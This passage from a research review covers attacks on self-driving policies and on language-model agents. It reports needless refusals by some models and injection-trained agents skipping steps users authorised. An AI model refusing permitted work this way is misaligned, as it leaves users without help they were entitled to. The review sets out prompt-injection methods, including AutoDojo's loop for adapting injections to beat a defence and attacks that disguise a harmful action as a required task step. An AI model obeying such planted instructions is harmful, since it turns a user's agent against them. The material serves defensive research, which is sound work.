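Simulated traffic rarely includes anyone who wants a self-driving car to fail, but real traffic can. A hostile road user could cause a collision or stall the car, either directly or by misleading its software, for example into treating an open road as closed. Researchers who attack driving systems in simulation mostly count collisions, whereas the protesters who disrupted San Francisco's robotaxis in 2023 stalled them.

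### GIGAFLOW's simulated traffic

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes GIGAFLOW, a simulator in which Apple trained a driving policy entirely by self-play. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or about 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a machine with eight graphics processors. Each simulated world holds up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by one network. Training used no recordings of human driving. The network receives the positions and speeds of up to 20 neighbours, but not their destinations.

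Copies of one policy would normally drive alike, so the researchers randomly varied each road user's size, handling and reward. The reward combines points for reaching a destination with penalties for faults such as crashing, leaving the road and running red lights. A driver with a small crash penalty takes more risks, some drivers run red lights, and a few drive against the traffic. No driver can see another's penalties, so each has to cope with all of these styles. This is like the domain randomisation used for walking robots, but it varies the other drivers' rewards as well as the physics.

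The researchers also added two kinds of erratic driver. Up to 5% of road users occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake sharply for no reason. The researchers wanted a defensive driver that stays safe even if no one else cooperates.

Every simulated driver in GIGAFLOW is trying to reach a destination, and none is rewarded for hitting or obstructing others, so the traffic includes careless and selfish drivers but not hostile ones. The simulator also applies a small penalty for each moment of driving but waives it while the car is stationary, to encourage waiting at junctions. From these facts alone, someone could predict that a person standing in front of the car would hold it up for a long time. The car might escape if it had another route, since in one test it drove around an obstruction 156 metres ahead.

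### How self-play drivers handle unfamiliar traffic

GIGAFLOW's policy beat the previous best results on three independent driving benchmarks without training on any of them. On one of these, Waymax, it collided in 187 of 44,097 short scenarios taken from real traffic. The researchers reviewed each collision and judged only five to be both avoidable and the policy's fault. In 41.7% of the cases, the scenario began with a collision already under way, and in 55.6%, a simulated driver caused an unavoidable collision, for example by swerving into the car. Excusing those collisions is reasonable when comparing driving skill, but a hostile driver could swerve into the car on purpose.

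Careful driving offers only limited protection against this. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained a smaller policy by a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each driver a randomly chosen penalty for crashing. The 10% of drivers with the lowest penalties were involved in 49% of collisions, compared with about 19% expected if drivers were paired at random, and the other driver's penalty made little difference.

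Cusumano-Towner and colleagues' policy averaged 17.5 years of driving, or over 3 million km, between incidents, while American drivers average about 829,000 km per crash reported to the police. But every other road user in the test ran the same policy, with settings that put safety first. The test therefore shows that copies of the policy rarely crash into one another, but it doesn't show that the policy would be safer than a human driver among human road users.

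No attack on GIGAFLOW's policy seems to have been published. The closest evidence comes from similar policies in traffic that is unfamiliar but not hostile. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) trained driving policies for up to 100 billion steps of self-play. These policies caused almost no collisions among policies of the same kind, but about ten times as many among simple rule-based cars that follow their lane and keep their distance. More training didn't steadily narrow the gap. Unfamiliar traffic harmed these policies' performance, whereas random novelty did little harm to the simulated runner in You Shall Not Pass.

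Distelzweig and colleagues credit GIGAFLOW's varied rewards with reducing this problem. Self-play drivers don't always fail this test. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports that the gains from its self-play method persisted when the other cars replayed recorded human driving, which doesn't react to the self-driving car, and when they were controlled by policies from separate training runs.

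Copies of a policy can also settle on habits that people don't share. Sisask and colleagues staged 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one coming from a side road. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way 59% of the time, and hiding the other car's yield line changed only one result. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, 2026) warn that pure self-play can produce driving conventions that work well but are incompatible with people.

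### Searching for likely accidents

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail. Lee (2018) demonstrated it in *Adaptive Stress Testing* on a prototype system for preventing aircraft collisions, and others then applied it to cars. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) describes a version in which a car approaches a crosswalk.

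1. The engineer defines a failure, such as the car hitting a pedestrian.
2. At each moment, an attacker chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and speed.
3. The attacker loses points for each choice according to how unusual it is. If the run ends without a collision, it also loses points for the distance left between the car and the pedestrian.
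4. Reinforcement learning finds the choices that lose the fewest points.

The search measures unusualness by the Mahalanobis distance, which for a single quantity is the number of standard deviations from its average. If accelerations follow a bell curve, an acceleration two standard deviations from the average is about 14% as likely as the average. Without the penalty for unusualness, the attacker could have pedestrians leap in front of the car when it was too late to brake, and an engineer would learn nothing about the car from those collisions. Because the search includes false readings, it can also find collisions caused by the car misjudging the pedestrian's position.

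*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) reports that deep reinforcement learning found more probable failures than Monte Carlo tree search, and found them more efficiently. However, the method estimates likelihood using a model of ordinary pedestrians. That model may assign almost no probability to the movements of someone who steps out deliberately, so the method is better suited to finding accidents than attacks.

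A newer method, ADV-0, adjusts the attacker as the driver improves. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains the two in turn as a zero-sum game. The ideal attacker would pick each possible movement of another car with probability proportional to

(probability in normal traffic) × e^(−J/τ)

where J is the total reward the driver would earn and τ controls how strongly the attacker prefers harmful movements. Suppose τ is 1, and another car either stays in its lane (90% of the time, leaving the driver with a reward of 5) or cuts in (10%, leaving 2). The weights are 0.9 × e^(−5) ≈ 0.0061 and 0.1 × e^(−2) ≈ 0.0135, so the attacker cuts in 69% of the time. Since J covers progress and comfort as well as safety, the attacker can also gain by slowing the driver down.

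### Training on the cases found

*Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) tested whether dangerous scenes make useful training material. It gave two driving networks, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive, extra training on several kinds of scene. For one kind, it used a simplified imitation of each network to find scenes that the network would handle badly. It then measured how often each network collided in NeuroNCAP, a simulated crash test in which the scene responds to the car's actions.

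| Extra training | SparseDrive collisions | DiffusionDrive collisions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.0% | 37.5% |
| Recovery data | 23.8% | 34.7% |
| Dangerous scenes written as rules | 17.9% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial scenes aimed at no particular network | 19.1% | 38.8% |
| Scenes aimed at the network itself | 12.2% | 19.2% |

Training on targeted scenes helped both networks most, and DiffusionDrive gained little or nothing from the other scenes. Their normal driving hardly got worse. The comparison with untargeted adversarial scenes is imperfect, because the driving that the network learned to imitate in those scenes came from recordings and didn't react to the attacker.

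NeuroNCAP is a fixed test, so these results don't show how the retrained networks would handle a new attack aimed at them. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) gives some reason to doubt that they would handle it well. Its driving agents tended to do best against the scenario generator they had trained with, and those trained on a narrow range of attacks did noticeably worse against a different one. An agent trained on attacks of varying intensity coped better.

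Some attacks are impossible to survive, so they teach the driver little. *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) kept only scenes that a driver could get through safely. Compared with unrestricted attacks, this reduced crashes slightly, from 35.8% to 33.3% in adversarial traffic and from 16.0% to 14.8% in normal traffic.

Training against attackers can also make a car too timid. In *World Models as Adversaries*, Nie, Mei and colleagues (2026) try to prevent this by penalising their driver for moving too far from its original behaviour. They also score it by how much worse it does than the original driver under the same attack, so losses that neither could avoid don't count against it. *RiskStage* (2026) found that three driving networks did best in simulations that respond to the car when adversarial scenes made up 25% or 50% of the extra training data, rather than 100%. Training can reduce collisions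 without causing more stalls. In *PCASim* (2026), it cut collisions with adversarial vehicles by about 30%, while the number of runs that timed out stayed stable.

### Why a careful driver can be blocked

Attackers trying to crash a self-driving car can stall it instead. *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) set attackers against Autoware, a driving program, on a simulated 60-metre route, and revised both sides over eight rounds. In 40 matches, the car reached its goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and collided six times. The study counts a timeout as a tie, although a protester who wanted to block the car would consider it a success. The experiment was run once, with one attack-free trial at the start, so some of the timeouts may have had causes other than the attacks.

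Driving isn't zero-sum, because two drivers can both lose, so even an optimal driver may be exploitable. A simple example, with invented payoffs, shows how an ideal driver can still be blocked. A car meets a person at a narrow gap, and the payoffs to the car are:

| | Person gives way | Person blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Car goes | +1 | −100 |
| Car waits | 0 | −1 |

If the person blocks with probability q, going is worth (1 − q) − 100q = 1 − 101q on average, and waiting is worth −q. Going is better only if q is below 1%. Once the person clearly won't move, the car should wait and lose 1 point, because going would lose 100. The person can block the car as often as they like, provided they don't mind wasting their own time.

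If we treat the person as a pure enemy, a car that always waits has an exploitability of 0, because no policy can guarantee the car more than −1. But preparing for the worst opponent makes it a poor driver in ordinary traffic, where it gains nothing from people who would have given way.

Letting a blocked car reverse, choose another route or call for help makes blocking less disruptive, and is safer than having the car never give way. People might stop blocking a car that was known never to give way, since they don't want to be hit. But the threat works only if the car would really hit someone, and it would also hit people who had fallen or hadn't seen it.

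Better training can also remove stalls that nobody intends. Sisask and colleagues' car sometimes tried to pass a vehicle while another was coming towards it. Both cars braked, and neither moved again. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026) say in *CounterPlay* that most failures of a well-trained self-play driver are timeouts in which it keeps giving way or stays deadlocked. Their method returns to an earlier moment in a failed drive and tries again in five styles, from cautious to aggressive. It keeps a retry only if the car arrives and no other vehicle crashes or leaves the road when it otherwise wouldn't have, or sooner than it otherwise would have. If the retry passes a second check, the policy learns to imitate it in its normal style.

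This resolved a substantial fraction of the timeouts with 1% of the original amount of training, and it balanced safety and progress better than making the car more aggressive did. It should help when the other driver would eventually give way, but not when the other driver is determined to stay put.

### Traffic cones in San Francisco

In July 2023 an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel encouraged people to disable robotaxis run by Waymo and Cruise by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. California's regulator was about to decide whether the companies could expand their services. According to Fortune (2023), the group told people in a video to find a cone, make sure the car was empty, and place the cone gently on it. KQED reports that the car's side lights then flashed orange and it sat still. Mission Local (2023) followed one group that stopped a Waymo and a Cruise in the middle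 of a street within 45 minutes. In the group's experience, company staff could arrive to free a car in as little as ten minutes.

Waymo and Cruise trained these cars with extensive driving on real roads as well as in simulation, so the protests aren't evidence that a policy from a simulator fails in the real world. The engineers may also have intended the cars to stop. A car with an unexpected object on its bonnet may have a blocked sensor or a person beside it, and it cannot remove the object.

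Still, the protest was predictable. Robotaxis had already been getting stuck on their own, and San Francisco's fire department had logged more than 60 incidents involving them since May 2022, according to KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023). Anyone who knew that the cars stopped when their software couldn't determine how to proceed could have guessed that people would cause such stops on purpose.

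There seems to be no public account of a software change by either company in response. Making the car ignore cones would be a bad fix, because cones also mark real roadworks and accidents. Sending someone to remove the cone gets the car moving again but doesn't prevent the next stall.

### Incidents in late 2026

Cones were still stopping Waymo's cars in November 2026. Tangermann (2026), in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*, reports that a man in Denver had stopped dozens of them by pulling his car in front of them, setting out cones and throwing eggs. The district attorney's office declined to press charges because it saw no damage, but was collecting evidence in case it found some. Waymo put its costs at about $2,000 and said it works with the police on such incidents.

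Tangermann says the cars' programming treats cones as no-go zones, but also that cones work by obstructing the cameras. The difference affects how to fix the problem. Better judgement might help a car that mistakes the man's cones for a real road closure, but a car that stops because its camera is covered has made no such mistake. The cones in Denver stood around the cars, so the incidents don't show whether a cone on the bonnet still works. The man's Toyota would probably stop a car even without cones.

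A false assumption can also make a car drive too aggressively. On November 6, 2026, California police were holding back freeway traffic while they cleared debris. A Waymo edged towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitated, as Potter recounts in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The car may have classified the police line as ordinary slow traffic, although the video can't confirm that. Officers closed the gap, and the Waymo returned to its lane and waited.

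## Language-model agents trained with simulated users and tools

Anyone who can email a language-model agent, or edit a web page it reads, can try to change what it does, whereas hostile road users have to get near a self-driving car to interfere with it. The agent is a language model that can call tools, which are programs that do things like search a database, send a message or pay a bill. It reads a person's request, then calls tools and reads their results until the task is done. Developers often train and test these agents in simulated workplaces, where software supplies the customers, the records and sometimes the web pages.

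### A simulated customer-service desk

τ-bench, a widely used test, simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. As Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, one language model plays a customer with a written goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle. The agent talks to this customer, reads and changes records in a database, and has to follow the company's policies. At the end, a program compares the database with the expected result and marks the task as passed or failed.

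Developers can also generate such workplaces automatically. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write each workplace as a program with its own records and tools, then invent tasks and write the checks that grade them. One workplace cost about $0.59. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a web agent without any websites, using a language model to predict the page that would appear after each click.

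Unless their designers add complications, these simulators assume that tools return trustworthy data and work first time, that users cooperate and stay on topic, and that the automatic check can detect success.

### Four differences between practice and use

*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* sorts these assumptions into the four categories used in robotics, as shown in the table below. It defines the gap as an agent's score in the simulator minus its score on the same measure in real use.

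| Part | What training tends to assume | What real use can bring | Suggested remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Clean requests in English | Typos, other languages, badly transcribed speech | Vary the inputs at random |
| Actions | A few clearly different tools | Many similar tools, some with misleading names | Filter out invalid calls |
| Transitions | Tools that respond at once and in full | Timeouts and incomplete responses | Make simulated tools fail as real ones do |
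| Rewards | Only a correct answer counts | Delays and fees matter too | Include those costs in the reward |

Its main example concerns observations. When people write in Chinese or Hindi, an agent often understands the request and picks the right tool, but fills in a value in the user's language where the tool expects English. The error rate rose from 13.5% in English to 28.5% in Chinese for GPT-5, and from 5.5% to 46.5% for the open model Qwen3-Next-80B. All five models tested made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese or Hindi, although Igbo is presumably much rarer in their training data, so errors don't simply increase as languages become less familiar.

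These are accidents. The same scheme would class a hostile message as an observation gap, like a typo, but an attacker can choose the words most likely to work. Training with random pushes prepared walking robots poorly for deliberately chosen ones, and training with random typos may likewise prepare agents poorly for deliberately chosen messages.

### Real customers are harder to serve

Zhou and colleagues tested the assumption that users cooperate. They recruited 451 people to play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same customers. The agent, GPT-5.2 in every case, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers.

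The simulated customers were more polite than real ones and gave more information at the start. Only 1% of messages from GPT-4o, one of the simulators, were short, compared with 29% of people's messages, and 49% were polite, compared with 15% of people's. A real customer might ask for help with a return and give only a first name, while a simulated one also gives an email address, an order number and a date. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, also found that simulated users were more polite than real ones and more likely to ask questions.

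The assumption that customers are helpful made the direction of the error predictable, since an agent that has dealt only with helpful customers should do worse with less helpful ones. But replacing the simulator with people changes everything about the customer at once, so the study can't show which customer habit causes the difference. The people were also paid to play a role and had no real travel plans at stake.

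Making a simulated customer more realistic is hard. When Zhou and colleagues instructed GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, its overall similarity to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. The agent succeeded less often with four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users than it did with people. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models playing their parts badly, so a simulated customer that is harder to serve isn't necessarily more realistic.

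The automatic grading program was also an unreliable guide to what customers thought. People judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful, and a third of those it marked as successes to be failures or only partial successes. An agent trained on its grades would learn to meet the program's criteria, even where customers would disagree.

### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone puts instructions into data that an agent will read, such as an email, a review or a web page. The user plays no part in the attack and usually doesn't know about it. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) describes a February 2026 incident in which an attacker took over a coding agent with a specially written GitHub issue title. The agent read the title and ran the attacker's code.

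Anyone who noticed that the simulated tools always returned trustworthy data could have predicted this kind of attack, just as poker programmers expected bets that were not on their lists. Predicting which wording will work is harder. In Mou and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 carried out 1.2% of hidden instructions written in a style that researchers had long used in tests, but 33% to 59% of those written in five other styles.

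Odd text in a tool's result does little harm by itself. GPT-4.1 completed 78.6% of its ordinary tasks without an attack and 75.9% when the tool results contained the old style of injection, which it almost always ignored. It completed 41.3% with the most disruptive style. The comparison is imperfect because the old style may have been familiar to the model.

### How AutoDojo adapts to a defence

Many defences against hidden instructions did well in AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces that includes a bank, a travel agency and an office chat. AgentDojo's hidden instructions never change, so a defence can do well by recognising their wording. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with instructions that adapt to the defence. The attacker isn't told which defence the agent has or what the user will ask, and gets only the success rate of each attempt.

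1. It tries some known injections and ranks them by how many different user requests each one hijacks.
2. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reads the ranking and works out what kind of defence is probably active and why some attempts failed.
3. The model writes one new injection, either by improving a successful one or by trying another approach.
4. The attacker tests the new injection on the defended agent and adds the result to the ranking. It repeats steps 2 to 4 six times and keeps the best new injection.

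The table shows how often attacks succeeded against an agent running on GPT-4o-mini.

| Defence | Method | AgentDojo's fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detects hostile text | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | Removes hostile text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| ProtectAI | Detects hostile text | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits tool calls and checks text for conflicts with the task | 2.6% | 6.4% |

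With no defence, AutoDojo succeeded 52.4% of the time, so PIGuard still stopped almost half of the attacks, though on the fixed test it appeared to stop all of them. GPT-4o-mini is an old, weak model, and newer models resist attacks better without a defence. Against Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence, the fixed attack succeeded only 0.3% of the time, so any defence added to that model would look good on the fixed test.

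Attacks worked best when the user's request left the agent to decide what to do from the data it read. Ma and colleagues sorted the tasks by how much the request specified. Some requests gave every detail, such as a new postal address. Others named the action but left details to a file, as in "pay the bill in this file". The vaguest named no action, such as a request to do everything on a to-do list at a web address. AutoDojo's attacks beat the PIGuard detector in 17.3% of the fully specified tasks and 54.2% of the vaguest ones. If an agent expects to find its tasks in a document, an attacker can add a task that looks like an ordinary entry, and a detector has nothing suspicious to find.

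### Rules about where a value came from

Two of the defences, CaMeL and ROPE, track where each piece of information came from and restrict what the agent may do with it, so they don't have to recognise hostile text as a detector does. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay £500 to a landlord's account, and an email in the inbox contains a hidden instruction to pay a different account. ROPE accepts a sensitive value, such as the account to be paid, only if it can trace that value to the user. The attacker's account number came from the email, so ROPE blocks the payment however the attacker words the instruction.

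Rewording can't defeat either defence if its rules are right. In each of the three groups of tasks, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time against ROPE, DRIFT and Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use for a given request. Attacks on DRIFT succeeded more than twice as often when they adapted, probably because DRIFT also relies on a language model to judge whether text conflicts with the user's task, and an attacker can try to mislead that model.

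Such a rule, like the patch that stopped KataGo from passing too early, depends on its author knowing which actions are harmful. When a user asks an agent to pay the bill in a file, the account number has to come from the file. If the rule forbids this, the agent can't pay the bill, but allowing it also helps anyone who can edit the file. CaMeL, the most secure defence overall, reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed more than any other defence on four of the five models. ROPE and Progent reduced it much less, by at most seven percentage points.

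### Is the simulator to blame?

Training with simulated tools that never return malicious content may teach an agent to trust whatever a tool returns, which would make it vulnerable to prompt injection. Agents could also be vulnerable regardless of the simulator, because a language model receives the user's request and the tool's result as parts of one text and doesn't reliably separate instructions from data. If the simulator is the main cause, adding hostile content to it should make agents much less vulnerable, and training outside it should help less.

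Mou and colleagues came closest to testing this directly. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, in workplaces that were either clean or contained three styles of hidden instruction, then attacked it with three other styles. Attacks succeeded 37.2% of the time before training, 28.8% after clean training and 26.9% after hostile training, so clean training alone produced most of the improvement. But a model trained on all six styles, including the three in the test, still followed 25.5% of the instructions. The hostile training may therefore have been too weak for the experiment to show much difference.

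Training an agent in simulations without attacks can also make it easier to attack. After Qwen3-4B learned to imitate successful runs in attack-free workplaces, its task completion rate rose from 38% to 67%, but the attack success rate also rose, from 25.1% to 29.9%. The model may have become better at following instructions in general, including an attacker's. We would expect this if agents learned to trust users and tools that were always honest in training, but the same training reduced attack success against the larger Qwen3-8B from 36.1% to 22.5%.

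Hashmi and colleagues trained a web agent first on ordinary tasks and then against an attacker that could add one notice to a page. The first stage raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 48.1% to 54.3%, and the second raised it to 57.5%. An agent trained only against the attacker did almost as well (57.0%), so the benefits of the two stages overlap.

Hashmi and colleagues also tested the agent against attacks by Kimi K3, a much stronger model that was not used in training. After training, the agent's completion rate under attack rose from 23.0% to 30.7%. But its completion rate without an attack also rose, from 74.9% to 81.3%, so much of the gain may come from general skill. Kimi K3's attacks lowered completion by about 52 percentage points before training and 51 afterwards. All the attacks took place in the simulated web, so they don't show how the agent would do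 on real pages.

Chen and colleagues found a much larger effect without a simulated workplace. They took ordinary instruction-following examples, each with a trusted request and some untrusted data, and hid a second request in the data. An earlier defence, Meta-SecAlign, had used fixed templates to insert the hidden requests. Chen and colleagues instead had a language model rewrite each hidden request up to 240 times, testing it on the latest version of the model being trained. They then used the most effective wording for training.

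They also changed what the training aims for. Meta-SecAlign keeps the model close to its original behaviour so that it doesn't lose its skills. On a text containing an attack, though, the original behaviour is to obey the attacker. The new method, SecPO, uses a different target:

target response to the attacked text = original model's response to the same text without the attack

This protects the model's skills without preserving the weakness. The table shows how often three kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, another small model. Two were searches with up to 800 attempts per example, and the third was a trained attacker with ten.

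| Training | Genetic search | Tree search | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 100% | 98.7% |
| Fixed templates (Meta-SecAlign) | 89.1% | 84.6% | 95.1% |
| Strong attacks, old target | 29.2% | 31.9% | 23.5% |
| Strong attacks, new target | 12.3% | 12.2% | 7.0% |

Meta-SecAlign reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 98.1% to 1.8%, but its protection was mostly limited to attacks like those used in its training. Training against stronger attacks protected the model against methods not used in training, including a new attacker trained against each version of the model. This defense largely withstood a new attack, unlike the repairs to KataGo's ring weakness.

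The protection also carried over to agents. Chen and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3.6-27B on the same examples, none of which involved tools. In AgentDojo, an adaptive attacker with 800 attempts per task succeeded in 8.8% of cases against this model, compared with 81.3% against the undefended model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The agent also resisted instructions written on images, although it had trained only on text.

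These results suggest that agents need the missing practice but don't have to get it in a workplace. The weakness seems to be a general confusion between instructions and data that agents already have before they enter the simulator. Training in an honest simulator doesn't correct this confusion and may sometimes make it worse. The results may not fully apply to real agents, because the software always labeled untrusted text for Chen and colleagues' models, and a real agent may not have such clear labels.

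The attacks that still worked tended to present the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In one case, according to a project's instructions, its tests would pass only if the agent created an unrelated file with weak encryption code. The agent created the file and also completed the user's task, which might make the attack hard for the user to notice.

### Current models

OpenAI now trains its models on a very large scale to resist hidden instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI adds attacks to ordinary training tasks. The training system pauses the agent at a tool call and lets an attacking model edit the result. The attacker earns a reward if the agent follows the hidden instructions, and the agent earns one for resisting them and finishing the user's task. The attacker faces many different agents that are learning at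 the same time, rather like the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. A checking step rejects edits that a real outsider couldn't make.

The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series and succeeded in more test scenarios than human experts did. It also hijacked a real vending machine run by AI. OpenAI then used GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model as of July 2026, but they consider the problem far from solved.

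Anthropic reports that its Claude model Mythos 5 achieved the best result so far on Gray Swan's external prompt-injection test. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety tests, reports that the next version resisted hidden instructions even better. A good score on an external test is encouraging, but PIGuard's perfect score against fixed attacks shows how much such scores depend on whether the attacker adapts.

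Agents can also resist attacks by refusing too much. In AgentDyn, a test in which agents must change their plans based on what they read, Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed 70.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 83.3% for GPT-5.5. Needless refusals accounted for much of the shortfall. Their own model completed 71.7% both before and after its security training, so greater security doesn't always reduce task completion.

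*RAISED* (2026) describes a related side effect in models trained to resist injection. They sometimes skip a step that the user has authorised because it was mentioned in a tool's result rather than by the user. Such an agent would ignore a forged entry on a to-do list, but it might also skip the genuine entries.

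## General methods for preparing agents for unforeseen opponents

Most repairs to poker programs, Go programs and robots came after somebody found an attack. More general methods are meant to prepare an agent for attacks nobody has found yet. A designer can plan for the worst of many possible environments, train the agent against more varied opponents, correct the simulator, or monitor the agent for problems while it is in use.

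### Planning for the worst environment in a set

Robust optimisation looks for the policy with the best worst case over a set of possible environments. Its standard mathematical form is the robust Markov decision process. Let P stand for the probabilities of each next state after each action. The designer doesn't know P exactly, only that it belongs to a chosen set U, and looks for the policy π that achieves

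max over π of [ min over P in U of E(r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …) ]

where E is the expected value, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ makes later rewards count for less.

*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example small enough to solve by hand. An agent picks one of two actions, lands in a good state worth 1 point or a bad state worth 0, and then returns to the start. The first action leads to the good state with probability p and the second with probability 1 − p. Suppose the simulator has p = 0.9. The table shows the best worst-case policy for three choices of the set, and how often each policy reaches the good state.

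| Values of p the designer allows for | Best worst-case policy | Guaranteed | If p is really 0.9 | If p is really 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 only | Always the first action | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | Always the first action | 60% | 90% | 20% |
| 0.2 to 0.9 | Each action half the time | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A designer who allows for values of p from 0.6 to 0.9 gets the same policy as one who trusts the simulator completely, and that policy gives no protection if p is really 0.2. The widest set protects the agent in that case, but lowers its performance by 40 percentage points if the simulator is right. The choice of set is therefore also an assumption, and the guarantee holds only if the set contains the true value of p.

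One way to choose the set is to measure the real system. *Efficient Solution and Learning of Robust Factored MDPs* (2025) builds the set from data so that it contains the true environment with a probability the user specifies. This works for something like an unknown friction coefficient, but not for an opponent who changes behavior after the designer has collected the data.

The shape of the set matters as well as its size. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that many methods keep the calculation manageable by choosing the worst probabilities separately for every state and action. In the example, the two actions' chances of success always add up to 100%. A method that ignores this link can assume an impossible environment where the first action's chance is 20% and the second's is 10%. The best worst-case policy is then to take the first action every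 time, which guarantees 20%, so the designer gives up a policy that guaranteed 50%. Grand-Clément also covers a less restrictive version that keeps the links between actions in the same state.

*Robust Successor Features* (2026) criticises worst-case planning as overly pessimistic because it treats the environment as an adversary. This objection is fair when the unknown is a physical property such as friction, but weaker when it is an opponent who is trying to win. Even so, few real opponents will find the worst case.

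### Training against an artificial adversary

Nobody can calculate the worst case exactly for a large neural network, so researchers train an adversary to approximate it. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) modeled simulator errors as extra forces. Unexpectedly high friction, for example, resembles a push against the direction of motion. Their adversary applied forces to chosen points of a simulated body and received the negative of the agent's reward. They alternated between training the agent and training the adversary, keeping the other fixed each time.

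The resulting agents coped better with changed masses and friction than ordinary ones. They also did better when the researchers froze them and trained new adversaries against them. But the new adversaries were similar to the ones from training, and the designers had chosen where adversaries could push. For instance, the adversary of a one-legged hopping robot could push only the robot's foot.

The designer also has to decide how strong to make the adversary. If it is too strong, it always wins and the agent learns nothing. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, set a fixed limit on how much the adversary can alter each of the agent's actions. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Taming the Adversary*, also set a limit, but discouraged needlessly hard pushes as well by having the adversary try to maximise the agent's cost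 divided by the squared size of the adversary's pushes. A harder push therefore helps the adversary only if the cost rises by a larger proportion than the squared size of the push.

Lee and Lee tested this on a cart that balances two rods joined end to end. During training, their adversary could push with a force of up to 5. The trained controller never let the rods fall under constant pushes of up to 2. At 4, it let them fall in 8% of attempts, compared with 54–100% for the other controllers tested. At 6, outside the training range, it failed in 78% of attempts and the others in 87–100%. A push of 6 is also harder to resist, so leaving the training range doesn't fully explain the jump from 8% to 78%. The test pushes were constant, and a new adversary might have caused more falls at 4.

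Learning which pushes to use in training made a difference. Under a constant push of 2, a controller trained against random pushes had about four times the cost of Lee and Lee's controller. On an easier task with a single rod, however, their method ranked only third of six under the largest force.

Protection against one kind of disturbance may not extend to others. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks that can disturb an agent's observations, rewards, actions or surroundings. Existing methods often did poorly on the hard tasks, even when the benchmark disturbed only one of these.

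### Adding best responses to a pool of opponents

Worst-case planning needs a list of environments, but an opponent's possible strategies are hard to list. Policy-space response oracles, a method that Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2017, build the list during training. Each player has a pool of policies that may start with only one.

1. Every policy in one pool plays every policy in the other, and the average results go into a table.
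2. The program solves this table as a small game, which tells each player how often to use each policy in its pool.
3. Each player trains a best response to the other's mixture and adds it to its own pool.
4. The program repeats these steps until neither player can find a better response.

The method solves the version of matching pennies with a third move, in which the opponent can stand the coin on its edge. If both pools start with only heads, the opponent's best response is edge, which makes the agent lose 3 points, so edge joins the opponent's pool. The agent's best response to edge is tails. The agent now has heads and tails, the opponent has heads and edge, and in the solution to this 2×2 table the agent plays heads one time in three. That policy is optimal for the full game, so the process stops without the opponent adding tails.

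If the simulator leaves out edge, the same process leads to the 50/50 policy that edge exploits. Growing the pool can uncover legal strategies that self-play neglects, but not moves the simulator doesn't allow. In a large game, each best response also takes a full training run and is only approximate. AlphaStar's league training used a related idea by assigning some agents to find weaknesses in others.

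### Eighty opponents in Laser Tag

Czempin and Gleave (2022), in *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, tested a simpler method. They trained one agent against a population of opponents that differed only in their randomly initialized networks, and trained every opponent for as long as they trained the agent. They then froze the agent and trained new attackers against it.

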